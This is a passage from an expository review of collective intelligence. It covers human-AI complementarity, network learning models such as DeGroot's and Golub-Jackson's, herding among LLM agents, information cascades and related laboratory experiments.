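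The raters were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the questions, while the reverse was true on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right 78.0% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. This probably overstates the possible gain from combining them, because Shi and colleagues chose tasks on which a model scored below 70%, which leaves more errors to correct. Some of the raters' successes must also have been luck, since random guessing would be right on about half of the yes-or-no questions that an AI gets wrong.

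In practice, nobody knows in advance whether to believe the human or the model. Shi and colleagues tried rules that chose between them by how confident each was. Across 260 combinations of dataset and method, the best rule in each averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources, even though the researchers picked that rule after seeing the results. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found that their model was about as confident when wrong as when right, and that combining its answers with people's raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%.

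Forecasting data look even less favourable. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. Human and AI errors had a correlation of 0.963 on ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events, and 0.216 on forecasts of the results of 43 social science experiments.

They then tried to make the models' errors differ by prompting, for example by telling a model to argue against the obvious answer. The correlation became negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task, when the contrarian prompt moved it from 0.216 to −0.338 on the social science experiments. The model's own forecasts became less accurate, but combining them cautiously with the human forecasts reduced the squared error by about 6.5%, compared with 2.7% under the ordinary prompt.

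These results are compatible with those of Shi and colleagues. A correlation of 0.41 is lower than 0.60 but still positive, so people can be a better addition to a model than a second model would be and still share many of its mistakes.

The studies also measure errors differently. Shi and colleagues recorded whether each answer was right or wrong, whereas the error of a forecast is the stated probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Two forecasters who answer 50% to every question have identical errors, and so a correlation of 1, although they share no false belief. The figure of 0.963 may therefore partly reflect events that neither people nor models could predict.

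Positive correlation between human and AI errors matters more when people do not know how good the AI is. If they know exactly how its forecasts relate to the truth and to their own judgments, they can benefit from any new information it has. Byun and Wilder ask what someone can safely do knowing only that the AI is better than useless. A cautious person could raise their own estimate slightly when the AI's forecast is higher than that estimate would lead them to expect, and lower it slightly when the forecast is lower. If human and AI errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, a small enough adjustment always improves the estimate on average.

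If the errors are positively correlated, the AI's forecast may only be repeating the person's mistake. The move is then safe only if

γ < δ × n

where γ (gamma) is the largest amount of error the two might share, δ (delta) is the weakest link the AI's forecast might have with the truth (both measured as covariances), and n is the share of the variation in the person's judgments that is noise. For an expert with n = 0.2, the shared error must be less than a fifth of δ. For a poor judge with n = 0.8, it can be up to four fifths. Good judges therefore have the least room to benefit from an AI of unknown quality.

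### Hybrid crowds

A group can learn whom to trust on which questions if it has past cases with known answers. In *Wisdom from Diversity*, Abels and Lenaerts (2025) asked 18 language models whether news headlines were real, and combined their answers with people's answers from an earlier experiment. Half the headlines were real. In the other half, the researchers had swapped the group mentioned, for instance by replacing "men" with "women".

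Abels and Lenaerts used the Q-statistic to measure how much judges' errors overlap. It is 0 when two judges' errors are unrelated and 1 when they overlap as much as possible. The Q-statistic averaged 0.387 between people, 0.855 between models and 0.548 in mixed groups. The table shows the accuracy of groups of eight. Strong models are those that scored highest on a general knowledge test.

| Group of eight | Simple average | Weights learned for each topic |
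|---|---|---|
| People | 61.1% | 74.9% |
| Random models | 65.2% | 70.1% |
| People and random models | 64.1% | 77.7% |
| Strong models | 65.4% | 75.2% |
| People and strong models | 67.8% | 81.3% |

With a simple average, the mixed group beat the models only when Abels and Lenaerts selected strong ones. Even then it did not achieve complementarity, because it did not beat GPT-4o alone, which was right on 72.1% of the headlines. With learned weights, the mixed groups beat GPT-4o, the all-human groups and the all-model groups. The weights could favour the generally stronger models while giving people more influence on the topics where they did well.

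Mixing people and models also reduced a bias the models shared. The models tended to find good news about white people more believable than good news about Black people. On genuine headlines, this gap was 0.24 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for a simple average of models, but 0.04 when people and strong models were combined using learned weights.

This is one of the clearer cases of complementarity, but the evidence comes from a single set of headlines and models from 2024 or earlier. Unlike a confirmation tree, the method also needs past judgments from the same people. Such records may exist at a clinic with a stable staff but not on a website with changing volunteers.

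### Whether AI errors pass into the human crowd

People may also consult AI privately before giving what looks like an independent judgment. If many of them do, the models' shared errors could spread through a crowd without anyone deciding to combine human and AI judgments. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for signs of this on the forecasting site Metaculus.

Spiro first had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro answer 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, although the shared outcomes again account for part of it. The Metaculus crowd was more accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.084 compared with 0.161 for the best model.

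Spiro then examined 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022. For each, he compared the crowd's last forecast before November with its first forecast from February 2023 onwards. The crowd tended to move towards the models' answers, but this might have happened because both were moving towards the truth. After he controlled for the actual outcome, the remaining effect was small and not statistically significant. A model forecast 10 points above the crowd's earlier one raised the crowd's forecast by an estimated 0.2 points (95% confidence interval −0.3 to 0.7).

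This is weak evidence that AI errors do not spread. Spiro calculates that the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. Metaculus users are also skilled forecasters with little reason to copy a less accurate model, and the site's median forecast would not show copying by a minority. Nobody could have consulted GPT-4o or the other two models in early 2023, so the test could detect only influence from earlier systems that happened to make similar errors.

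Another comparison suggests that models may have learned some of their biases from people. Before ChatGPT's launch, the crowd tended to overestimate the chance of events on the same topics as the models later did, with a correlation of 0.87. But the correlation is based on five topics, and an unusual run of outcomes in one topic would make both the crowd and the models look biased in the same direction. The resemblance disappeared after the launch, though the change was not statistically significant.

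### What people add as models improve

A more accurate AI leaves fewer errors for people to correct, and those errors are harder to find. Suppose a person who is right 70% of the time disagrees with an AI on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the person is right in 37% of their disagreements. If the AI is right 95% of the time, that falls to 11%. The person still catches some of the AI's errors, but anyone who sides with the person without knowing when the AI is wrong will usually choose the wrong answer.

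Experiments show a similar pattern. In the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people and AI together outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) found that in consulting, data analysis and management tasks, people could still improve the work of models slightly better than themselves. Even the weaker models did better on average than people working alone, but with human help their grades rose from about 3.3–3.7 to about 4.3. People added nothing to the work of intermediate models and lowered the quality of work from the strongest, which scored about 5–6 on their own.

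People can also improve. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a study of fact-checking, unaided raters' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7% with practice, and AI assistance that had helped them earlier stopped helping. Choosing between the human and AI answers by confidence was still more accurate than either alone, at 90.3%. Confidence-based rules later failed on other tasks, so a method that works for one group of people and one model needs retesting when either changes.

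People are more likely to remain useful if they know something the AI does not. Berger and colleagues cite an argument by Choudhary and colleagues (2023) that mixed groups do best when a decision needs both digital data and experience that only people have. People had no such advantage in the skin cancer and deepfake tests, because they judged the same images and videos as the AI. A doctor who has examined the patient and asked about their history has information that an AI reading only the scan lacks, and this information can remain useful even if the AI becomes much better at reading scans.

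## Learning from neighbours in a network

In a network, each member sees the opinions of a few others, revises their own and lets others see the result. Nobody applies a rule to combine these opinions into one answer, as a clinic does when it uses a vote or a confirmation tree. Information therefore has to pass from neighbour to neighbour, and how much of it is lost depends on who listens to whom.

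The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a simple model of this process in 1974. In each round, every agent replaces its opinion with a weighted average of its neighbours' opinions and, usually, its own. For example, someone who estimates 100 might give half the weight to that estimate and a quarter to each of two friends, who say 120 and 160. The next estimate is then 50 + 30 + 40 = 120. All agents update at the same time, and each keeps the same weights from round to round.

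Opinions converge on a single value if every agent listens to every other, directly or through intermediaries, and at least one agent gives some weight to its own opinion. The final value is an average of the agents' initial opinions, each weighted by that agent's influence, and the influences add up to 1. An agent's influence is the sum of the influences of everyone who listens to it, each multiplied by the weight they give it, so an agent gains more influence when influential agents listen to it.

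The rule is naive because agents do not notice when the same information reaches them twice by different routes. In *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Golub and Jackson (2007) asked in which networks such agents still arrive at the truth.

### How much influence one member can keep

In a star network, a centre exchanges opinions with all the outer members, who do not hear one another. Suppose the centre gives half its weight to itself and splits the other half equally among the outer members, while each outer member gives half to the centre and half to itself. If c is the centre's influence, the outer members together have 1 − c. Half of each amount flows to the centre:

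c = ½c + ½(1 − c)

so c = ½. The number of outer members does not appear in the equation.

Suppose the right answer is 100, the centre starts at 120, and a thousand outer members start with estimates that average 100. After one round, the centre's estimate and the outer members' average are both 110. Both stay there, while the differences between the outer members halve each round, so all their estimates approach 110. The result would be the same with a million outer members.

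If all first estimates have independent errors of the same typical size, the network's consensus is as accurate as a simple average of N independent estimates, where N is 1 divided by the sum of the squared influences. In the star, the centre alone contributes ¼ to that sum, so the consensus is never more accurate than the average of four people's independent estimates.

Golub and Jackson proved that, when signals are independent and right on average, a growing society converges to the truth if and only if the influence of its most influential agent shrinks to zero. If all links are mutual and agents weight their neighbours equally, an agent's influence is proportional to its number of neighbours, so only an agent with disproportionately many neighbours can prevent convergence to the truth.

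A network that fails the condition can still be fairly accurate. If 1,000 people have ten contacts each, including one celebrity they all know, the celebrity's influence is 1,000/11,000, or about 9%. That share would be the same with a million people, so the network never becomes fully accurate as it grows. But the original 1,001 members are together about as accurate as 110 independent people, far better than four.

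An agent's influence depends on how much attention it receives relative to how much it gives. In a star network, if the outer members each give the centre a share x of their weight and the centre gives them a combined share y of its own, the centre's influence is x/(x + y). If x and y are both 1%, the centre's influence is one half, even though the agents barely listen to each other. If x is 1% and y is 99%, its influence is 1%. A hub can therefore be harmless if it listens to others much more than they listen to it.

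Influence can also build up indirectly, so counting an agent's direct followers can understate it. Suppose agents stand in a long line, and each gives 80% of its weight to the agent in front and 20% to the one behind. The first agent has no one in front, so it gives that 80% to itself. Only one other agent listens to the first agent directly, but the first agent's influence is about 75%.

Golub and Jackson also show that how quickly agents agree does not indicate how accurate their consensus is. If everyone adopts one agent's opinion, they agree after a single round and share that agent's error. Agents who each keep 99% of the weight on their own opinion and spread the rest evenly take a long time to agree, but they end up close to the truth.

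The condition depends on everyone starting with their own signal. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents*, a 2016 draft, considers networks in which some members start with no opinion. In these networks, a signal's final weight depends largely on how many members, weighted by their connections, are in its part of the network. The outcome may therefore reflect only a fraction of the signals, even where all of them would count in the usual model. The rule of fixed weights matters too. *Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State* (2018) uses a model without that rule, and there an agent's influence depends much more on the quality of its signal than on its number of neighbours.

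### Whether influence harms a crowd

Experiments with people have produced apparently opposite results. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reported harm from social influence. In the experiment, 144 people made estimates, saw others' estimates either as an average or in full, and then estimated again. Even mild influence made estimates more alike without making the crowd's estimate more accurate.

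By Page's identity, if diversity falls and the crowd's error stays the same, the average individual error must have fallen by as much as diversity did. The members therefore became more accurate on average, even though the crowd did not.

Lorenz and colleagues describe two further effects that do harm. The truth moves towards the edge of the range of estimates, and people become more confident without becoming more accurate. The three guesses of 90, 102 and 120 for a jar of 100 sweets illustrate the first effect. If each person twice moves their guess halfway to the average of 104, the guesses become 100.5, 103.5 and 108. The average is still 104, but the truth now lies outside the range, so an observer who used the range to judge the uncertainty would rule out the right answer.

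In *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) randomly assigned people to a decentralised network, a centralised network or a control group. Everyone in a decentralised network had the same number of neighbours. According to Northwestern University's *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?*, the participants estimated quantities such as the calories in a dish, and influence improved group estimates in the decentralised networks but worsened them in the centralised ones.

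DeGroot's rule alone does not explain the gain. If everyone has the same number of neighbours and gives them the same share of weight, all influences are equal and the group's average cannot move. The average can improve if people with better estimates give less weight to others. Suppose the person who guessed 102 sweets ignores the others, while the other two move halfway to the average. The guesses are then 97, 102 and 112, and their average improves from 104 to 103.7. People who know the answer reasonably well may revise their estimates less. But on a question where the confident people are wrong, the same mechanism would make the crowd's estimate less accurate.

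The two experiments conflict less than their titles suggest, because Lorenz and colleagues found no improvement in accuracy from influence, but no large loss either. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) cites a 2005 study in which feedback on others' answers, given as statistics or arguments, also improved accuracy. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, names centralisation as the key network property for the accuracy of crowds, though he is one of the three researchers behind the 2017 experiment.

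The effect of centralisation depends on people's initial estimates, so centralisation cannot be the whole answer. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) presents a model in which influence helps or harms depending on the group's initial diversity and accuracy, and calls the general question of whether influence helps ill-defined. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* makes a similar point in its title. For example, if ten people correctly guess 100 and an eleventh guesses 2,000, the plain average is 273. In a star like the one above with one of the ten at the centre, the group settles on 195, which is closer to the truth. With the eleventh person at the centre, it settles on 1,050. A randomly chosen centre therefore improves on the plain average in ten cases out of eleven and causes a much larger error in the other.

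### When less communication finds the truth more often

The members of these networks start with all the evidence they will ever have. Scientists can gather more, but what they test depends on what they already believe. The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed in 2007 that simulated scientists in this position can do better with fewer links between them. They repeatedly chose between two methods, tried the one they thought better, and updated their beliefs using their own and their neighbours' results. Communities arranged in a ring, where each scientist heard from only two others, settled on the better method more often than communities where everyone heard from everyone, but they took longer.

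Bad luck explains the difference. Suppose five pairs of laboratories test a new drug that is better than the old one, and each pair has a 20% chance of results that make it look worse. If all ten laboratories pool their results, that chance falls to about 3% (assuming normally distributed errors), but if the pooled results are misleading, everyone drops the drug, so no new evidence arrives to correct the mistake. If the pairs do not communicate at first, all five drop the drug only 0.03% of the time. Otherwise, at least one pair keeps testing it and can later convince the others.

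Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor found in 2017 that the advantage of less connected communities appears mainly on hard problems, where the community is small, the two methods differ little and each round brings little data. With more data, even a fully connected community rarely drops the better method. The result also doesn't show that separation itself helps, since laboratories that never shared results would learn nothing from one another.

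People show a similar pattern. In a laboratory experiment described in *Cultural selection shapes network structure*, dense networks at first helped groups solve a complex problem, but good solutions spread so fast that people explored less.

### Language models that read only some of their neighbours

DeGroot's agents take in everything their neighbours say, but a language model may have room in its prompt for only some of the messages sent to it, so it can end up learning from fewer neighbours than it is connected to. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models this limit with a number called the context width, w. Each agent gives every source a score, which is the agent's exposure to that source multiplied by the source's standing in the network. Standing is higher for sources that well-connected agents read. A source with score s gets a share of the agent's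 attention proportional to s^(1/w).

Suppose three sources have scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A width of 1 gives them shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. A width of 0.3 gives the top source 81%, the second 15% and the third 4%. A width of 3 gives them 39%, 33% and 29%.

Narrow attention does the most damage when everyone focuses on the same source. Liu and colleagues prove that if one source dominates and attention is narrow enough, a population of any size is worth at most eight independent members. With very wide attention and mutual links, a population of n agents is worth n independent members only if all of them have the same number of neighbours. When the researchers stopped counting a source's standing, narrow attention no longer caused herding, and in one test the group's error was 5.5 instead of about 42.

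They then tested small language models on reasoning problems in which each of 24 agents had a different clue and a confident agent with the wrong answer sat at the hub. Widening the context raised accuracy by 64 percentage points on these problems and by 61 points in Werewolf, a game in which 16 players try to unmask a hidden opponent. Without the misleading hub, accuracy no longer collapsed at narrow widths. The hub ran on the same model as the other agents, so the damage came from its position and its wrong answer, not from lower ability.

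The gains are large partly because the researchers had put a wrong source in the most influential position. They also set the context width by choosing whose messages each agent received, so the experiments do not show how narrowly language models attend to a long prompt on their own. The theory covers agents that keep some weight on their first opinion. The agents in the main tests did not, so the match between theory and results there is empirical, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

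Placing stronger agents at the centre of a network can also help. In a colouring task, where neighbours must choose different colours, Liu and colleagues mixed agents running on a 7-billion-parameter model with others running on a weaker 1.5-billion-parameter one. Networks of 8 agents had 1.5 fewer clashes with the stronger agents at the centre than at the edge, and networks of 50 had 10.6 fewer. A hub is useful when a group needs someone to organise its choices and there is no single wrong answer for everyone to copy.

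To prevent herding, the paper proposes an equaliser, which gives every source a scaling factor. After each round, a source's factor is multiplied by the total attention it received, where 1 is an equal share. If a source got three times its share, its factor triples. Agents divide the source's weight by this factor when they next allocate their attention. Once all the factors settle, every source gets the same total attention, and their influences become equal. Each agent needs only its own sources' factors, so no central planner has to find the hub.

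With one price update per round, the equaliser raised accuracy from 10% to 61% on the clue problems, but only from 5% to 18% in the shorter Werewolf games. Equal influence is best when all agents are equally well informed. If the hub is an expert, the equaliser reduces the influence of the best source, so an organisation that uses one needs some idea of whether its popular agents are better informed than the others.

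### An AI that everyone consults

A widely used AI assistant resembles the centre of a star network, because it learns from what people write and answers nearly everyone. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds such an AI to DeGroot's model. In each round, the AI mixes its previous answer with a weighted average of people's current opinions, and people mix its answer with what they hear from their neighbours. The AI starts with no opinion of its own, but it can still distort the outcome by changing how much each person's opinion counts.

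The main version of the model has a majority and a minority, whose members talk more within their group than across groups. Suppose the majority is twice as large as the minority, and a link within a group is five times as likely as one between groups. The majority should have 67% of the influence, because it has 67% of the signals. Without an AI, it has 76%, because its members mostly hear one another and make up a large share of the minority's contacts.

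The next version of the model adds an AI that weights everyone's opinion equally. The table shows the majority's final influence with a fast AI, which keeps 10% of its previous answer in each round, and with a slow one, which keeps 90%.

| Weight people give the AI | Fast AI | Slow AI |
|---|---|---|
| 20% in both groups | 72% | 69% |
| 5% in the majority, 50% in the minority | 78% | 72% |

In the second row, the fast AI makes matters worse because the minority replaces half of what it hears from its neighbours with the AI's answer, which mostly reflects the majority. The majority hardly listens to the AI. Slow updating helps because the AI's answer still reflects people's first opinions, from before the majority's influence spread.

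Acemoglu and colleagues prove a general version of this pattern. When the AI updates below a certain speed, a range of training weights lets it improve learning however much each group relies on it, across a wide span of segregation. Above that speed, essentially no weights meet this standard, which is demanding because the same weights must work for every pattern of reliance. If both groups rely on the AI equally, an AI that weights everyone equally always improves learning compared with having no AI, even when it updates quickly.

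Changing the training weights does not reliably solve the problem. An AI trained too heavily on the majority always does harm, and the harm grows with segregation. One trained more heavily on the minority, if people rely on it only a little, helps at moderate levels of segregation. At low levels it overcorrects, and at high levels the groups hear too little from each other to limit its influence.

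The case for slow updating also depends on the AI starting without errors. If it started with an independent opinion and everyone gave it a weight of 20%, that opinion would have an influence of 18% with the fast AI and 67% with the slow one, regardless of the number of people. A real language model has biases from training, so a slow AI could fail Golub and Jackson's condition badly.

An alternative is to use several local AIs, each trained on the group that has first-hand information about a topic. In the model, local AIs improve learning on every topic, and replacing them with one global AI worsens learning on at least one. The result assumes that each group relies on the AI for its own topic more than the other group does. The results are theoretical, and Acemoglu and colleagues circulated them as a working paper without peer review.

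An AI could also leave people with less information to combine. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model people who make less effort to learn when an AI gives them good personal advice. If the advice is accurate enough and effort responds strongly to it, general knowledge eventually disappears. This is less likely when people are better able to share what they find out.

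### Spread that depends on thresholds

Sharing a post or buying a phone is an all-or-nothing decision, so people can't simply average their contacts' choices. In threshold models, an agent acts once enough of its contacts have acted. In 2002, Duncan Watts analysed how actions spread through random networks when thresholds are fractions of an agent's contacts. If everyone's threshold is 20%, someone with four contacts acts as soon as one of them does, but someone with twenty needs four. A few first sharers can therefore spread a post widely only if enough agents have so few contacts that a single one sharing it persuades them. Extra links help a post reach more people but also make each person harder to persuade.

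Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, tested whether language models follow such a rule. Each agent ran on a small model, Mistral 7B, with instructions to maximise engagement on a social media platform. The prompt showed a political post and how many of the agent's contacts supported it, and the agent answered yes or no to sharing it. An agent that said no was asked again each time another contact shared the post. Baumann and Starnini call the resulting waves of sharing information cascades, although in the stricter sense of the term agents infer something from others' choices, which these agents need not do.

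Whether an agent shared a post depended on both the fraction and the number of its contacts who had shared it. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared, an agent shared at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, it shared between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. The choice of post made the most difference for agents with few contacts. When one of three contacts had shared, agents shared a post in favour of gun rights 82% of the time and each of the other three posts at most 23% of the time.

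To predict how far a post would spread, the researchers measured these probabilities for one agent at a time. An agent gets another chance to share each time one more of its contacts shares, so they combined the probabilities. If an agent has a 10% chance of sharing after one contact shares, 20% after two and 30% after three, the chance that it has shared by the time three contacts have is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%. They used these combined probabilities, worked out for every number of contacts, to calculate how many agents would share across a whole network.

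The predictions closely matched simulations with 1,000 LLM agents, including the proportion of initial sharers at which a post suddenly spread through most of the network. Predictions that ignored how many contacts an agent had were much worse, with an average error of 17 to 38 percentage points on a network with hubs. Measuring the response in one large group, as in the experiments on majority force, did not produce accurate predictions either.

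This success is not very surprising. As Baumann and Starnini point out, the agents had no memory and saw only the post and two numbers, so a complete record of their responses to those numbers should predict what they do. Even so, one post about defunding the police spread slightly earlier than predicted, and the cruder method was more accurate for that post on two of the three networks. The more useful finding is that testers have to measure an agent under the conditions it will face, which took about two million queries per post.

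The study covers one model, one prompt and four posts. Agents that remember earlier messages or know who sent them may respond differently each time, so measurements would also have to include those details. The evidence on people is mixed. On Skype, the fraction of contacts needed for adoption did not seem to depend on how many contacts someone had, while on Twitter, well-connected users were less likely to share any given message.

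## Information cascades and herding

In an information cascade, people follow others because they infer that the others know something, and this inference becomes so strong that their own evidence no longer affects what they do. Later people therefore learn nothing new from their choices. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of patients who turned down good kidneys for transplant because earlier patients in the queue had turned them down. People can also follow others without inferring that they know something. For example, someone may share a post because several contacts have shared it, without any view on whether it is true.

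### Four explanations for the same agreement

Suppose all ten clinics in a city buy the same scanner, one after another. There are at least four possible explanations:

- In an information cascade, later clinics see that earlier ones bought the scanner, infer that it must be good, and ignore their own doubts.
- In herding for other reasons, later clinics copy earlier ones without learning anything about quality. They may want to share technicians with their neighbours, or a manager may fear blame for an unusual choice.
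- In a monoculture, all ten clinics ask the same AI model, which recommends the same scanner to each. They would have bought it without knowing what the others did.
- The clinics may all have read the same sound trial, which showed that the scanner works.

Hiding the earlier purchases would show whether the clinics were copying. If they still all bought the same scanner, a shared model or shared evidence would explain it. Comparing separate cities would also help, because copying can lead them to different scanners, while a shared model or a sound trial would lead them to the same one. To tell a flawed shared model from good evidence, somebody has to check the choices against cases with known answers.

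Cascades are hard to distinguish from other kinds of copying. One test is to tell clinics that the earlier purchases were random. A clinic in a cascade would then return to its own evidence, because random purchases contain no information about the product, but a clinic that wants to use the same technicians as its neighbours would still copy their purchases.

| Explanation | If earlier choices are hidden | If earlier choices are known to be random | In separate groups |
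|---|---|---|---|
| Information cascade | Agreement weakens | Agents use their own evidence | May settle on different options |
| Herding for other reasons | Agreement weakens | Agents may still copy | May settle on different options |
| Monoculture | Agreement remains | Agreement remains | Same option, right or wrong |
| Same good evidence | Agreement remains | Agreement remains | Same option, usually right |

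Researchers can also ask people what they believe, as Kariv (2004) did in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*. Someone in a cascade thinks the popular option is probably better, while someone who follows the crowd for fear of standing out may privately think it worse. People can also have both motives. In *Information Cascades*, Hung and Plott (2001) added a reward for conformity to a cascade experiment and observed substantial cascades.

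### When signals are right two times in three

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) introduced the standard model. People decide one at a time whether to adopt something, such as a new type of seed, that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a private signal that is right with probability 2/3, independently of the others, and can see earlier people's choices but not their signals. Everyone wants to make the right choice and tosses a coin if the evidence is evenly balanced.

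Suppose the seed is good. Ann chooses first and follows her signal. Bob can infer Ann's signal from her choice. If his own signal agrees with it, he does the same as Ann, and if not, the two signals cancel out and he tosses a coin. The probability that both adopt is

2/3 × (2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 5/9

and the probability that both reject is

1/3 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 2/9.

In the remaining 2/9 of cases they choose differently. This reveals that their signals were opposed, so Carol, who comes third, is in the same position as Ann was.

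If Ann and Bob both adopted, Carol adopts too, regardless of her own signal. The probability of two adoptions is 5/9 if the seed is good and 2/9 if it is bad, which gives odds of 5 to 2 that it is good. An unfavourable signal halves these odds to 5 to 4, so the seed is still more likely to be good than bad. Others therefore can't infer Carol's signal from her choice. Dan, who comes next, has the same evidence from others as she had, so he and everyone after him also ignore their own signals.

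A correct cascade has thus begun after two people with probability 5/9, and a wrong one with probability 2/9. Each time a pair splits, the next pair faces the same probabilities, so the total probability of a wrong cascade is

2/9 + (2/9)² + (2/9)³ + … = 2/7

or about 29%. It stays at 2/7 no matter how many more people join. Cascades also start quickly. After ten people, only about one crowd in 1,800 has not yet entered one.

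Someone who decides alone is right 67% of the time, and a late member of this crowd about 71% of the time. If people voted without seeing one another's choices, a majority of 15 would be right 91% of the time, and a majority of 101 more than 99.9% of the time. The crowd has enough information, but almost none of it affects the outcome. This happens even though nobody reasons badly. Carol makes the choice that is best for her, but it doesn't reveal her signal to the people after her, who would choose better if they knew it.

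The order of the signals can decide the outcome. Two favourable signals followed by two unfavourable ones lead everyone to adopt, while the same four signals in reverse order lead everyone to reject. How people break ties also matters. If they always followed their own signals when the evidence was balanced, the first two choices would reveal both signals, and a wrong cascade would form one time in five.

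A slightly better-informed first person makes the crowd less accurate. Suppose Ann chooses first and her signal is right 68% of the time, while everyone else's is right two times in three. Bob, who chooses second, does best to follow her even when his signal disagrees. Everyone then relies on Ann's signal alone and is right 68% of the time, instead of the 71% they would reach if her signal were only as good as theirs. Bikhchandani and colleagues note in their 2021 review that judges in the ancient Hebrew high court voted in inverse order of seniority, so the judges whom others were most likely to follow did not vote first.

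Abhijit Banerjee published a similar model in 1992, with infinitely many options, only one of which pays. Suppose treasure lies somewhere along a road, and some people have a tip that is either exactly right or worthless. A spot where somebody is already digging might be the right one, while a spot chosen at random almost certainly is not. Others may therefore join the first digger, and a crowd can end up digging in the wrong place.

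### Why cascades break easily

A thousand adoptions in a cascade are no better evidence than the first two, because the other 998 people would have adopted regardless of their own signals. An observer who knows this should still put the odds that adopting is the right choice at 5 to 2.

One new piece of public evidence can therefore end a long cascade. Suppose a newspaper publishes a test of the seed that is right two times in three, and the result is unfavourable. The odds, which were 5 to 2, fall to 5 to 4. The next person with an unfavourable signal halves them again, to 5 to 8, and rejects the seed. People's choices now depend on their own signals again, and the crowd may settle on rejecting the seed. Bikhchandani and colleagues proposed in 1992 that this could explain why fashions and other mass behaviour can change suddenly.

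New information would end a cascade more easily than it would end agreement that depends on a penalty for dissent. If a firm punishes managers who buy unusual software, a bad review of the usual software may change what they believe without changing what they buy. Cascades also weaken if the world keeps changing, because early choices become outdated and eventually someone does better to follow their own signal.

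An observer who sees only the choices may badly misjudge how stable the agreement is. If a thousand people tested the seed separately and all adopted it, one unfavourable test would not change their minds. To the observer, they look the same as a thousand people in a cascade, whose agreement one such test might overturn.

### Finer choices and stronger signals

A yes-or-no choice hides most of what a person knows, since someone who is 55% sure makes the same choice as someone who is 95% sure. If people could state exact probabilities, those who came later could work out each earlier person's private signal, and the crowd would learn the truth. But adding just a few more options does not always help.

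Suppose the truth is either 0 or 1, signals are right 70% of the time, and each person's loss is the square of the distance between their answer and the truth. If the only options are 0 and 1, Ann, who answers first, follows her signal and has an expected loss of 0.3. If ½ is also an option, she chooses it whatever her signal is, because her loss is then only 0.25. Her answer doesn't reveal her signal, so everyone after her has no more information than she had and also answers ½. Adding the third option therefore raises the long-run root-mean-square error from about 0.39 to 0.5. With five evenly spaced options, Ann answers ¼ or ¾ depending on her signal, and the long-run error falls below 0.2.

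Weak signals require much more finely spaced options. If signals are right 51% of the time, 49 evenly spaced options still do not help. The next option above 0.5 is about 0.521, so 0.5 is still the best answer for someone who is 51% sure.

Very strong signals can also prevent wrong cascades. A signal that is right two times in three can change the odds by at most a factor of two, so it cannot outweigh a crowd whose choices imply odds of 5 to 2. If there is no limit to how strong a signal can be, someone will eventually receive one that outweighs the crowd. Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen showed in 2000 that people eventually learn the truth if and only if signals can be arbitrarily strong.

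Even if people eventually choose correctly, the expected time until the last wrong choice can be infinite if strong signals are rare enough. Learning stops if getting a signal has even a small cost, because someone who can copy a fairly reliable crowd has little reason to pay for evidence that probably won't change their decision.

### Cascades in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the model with two urns. One contained two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and the other contained one "a" and two "b". The experimenters picked an urn at random. Each participant in turn privately drew a ball from it, put the ball back, and publicly guessed which urn it was. Participants earned money for a correct guess. Each draw pointed to the correct urn two times in three, as in the example above.

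In 56 periods, early guesses made it rational for later participants to ignore the ball they had drawn. Cascades formed in 41 of those periods, and some led participants to the wrong answer.

The result does not show that people reasoned as the model assumes, because someone who counts each earlier guess and their own ball as one vote would also follow two matching guesses. In longer sequences, people using this simpler rule go wrong because they count the tenth guess in a cascade as new evidence. Spiwoks, Bizer and Hein (2005), in *Informational Cascades in the Laboratory*, repeated the experiment with 227 people and dispute the earlier interpretation. They report that fewer than 10% of participants could make the kind of deductions the theory requires.

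People may also give others' choices too little weight. *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019) reanalysed an urn experiment by Goeree and colleagues with sequences of 20 or 40 people. In theory, a wrong cascade should have continued to the end of the sequence, but participants followed their own draws often enough for wrong guesses to become less common.

### Music Lab

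The best-known experiment on popularity, Music Lab, had people choose songs, a task with no correct answer. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published it in 2006. Visitors to a website could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. The researchers sent each visitor to one of nine separate "worlds" with the same songs. In one, the independent world, visitors saw no information about other people's choices. In the other eight, they saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song, with all counts starting at zero.

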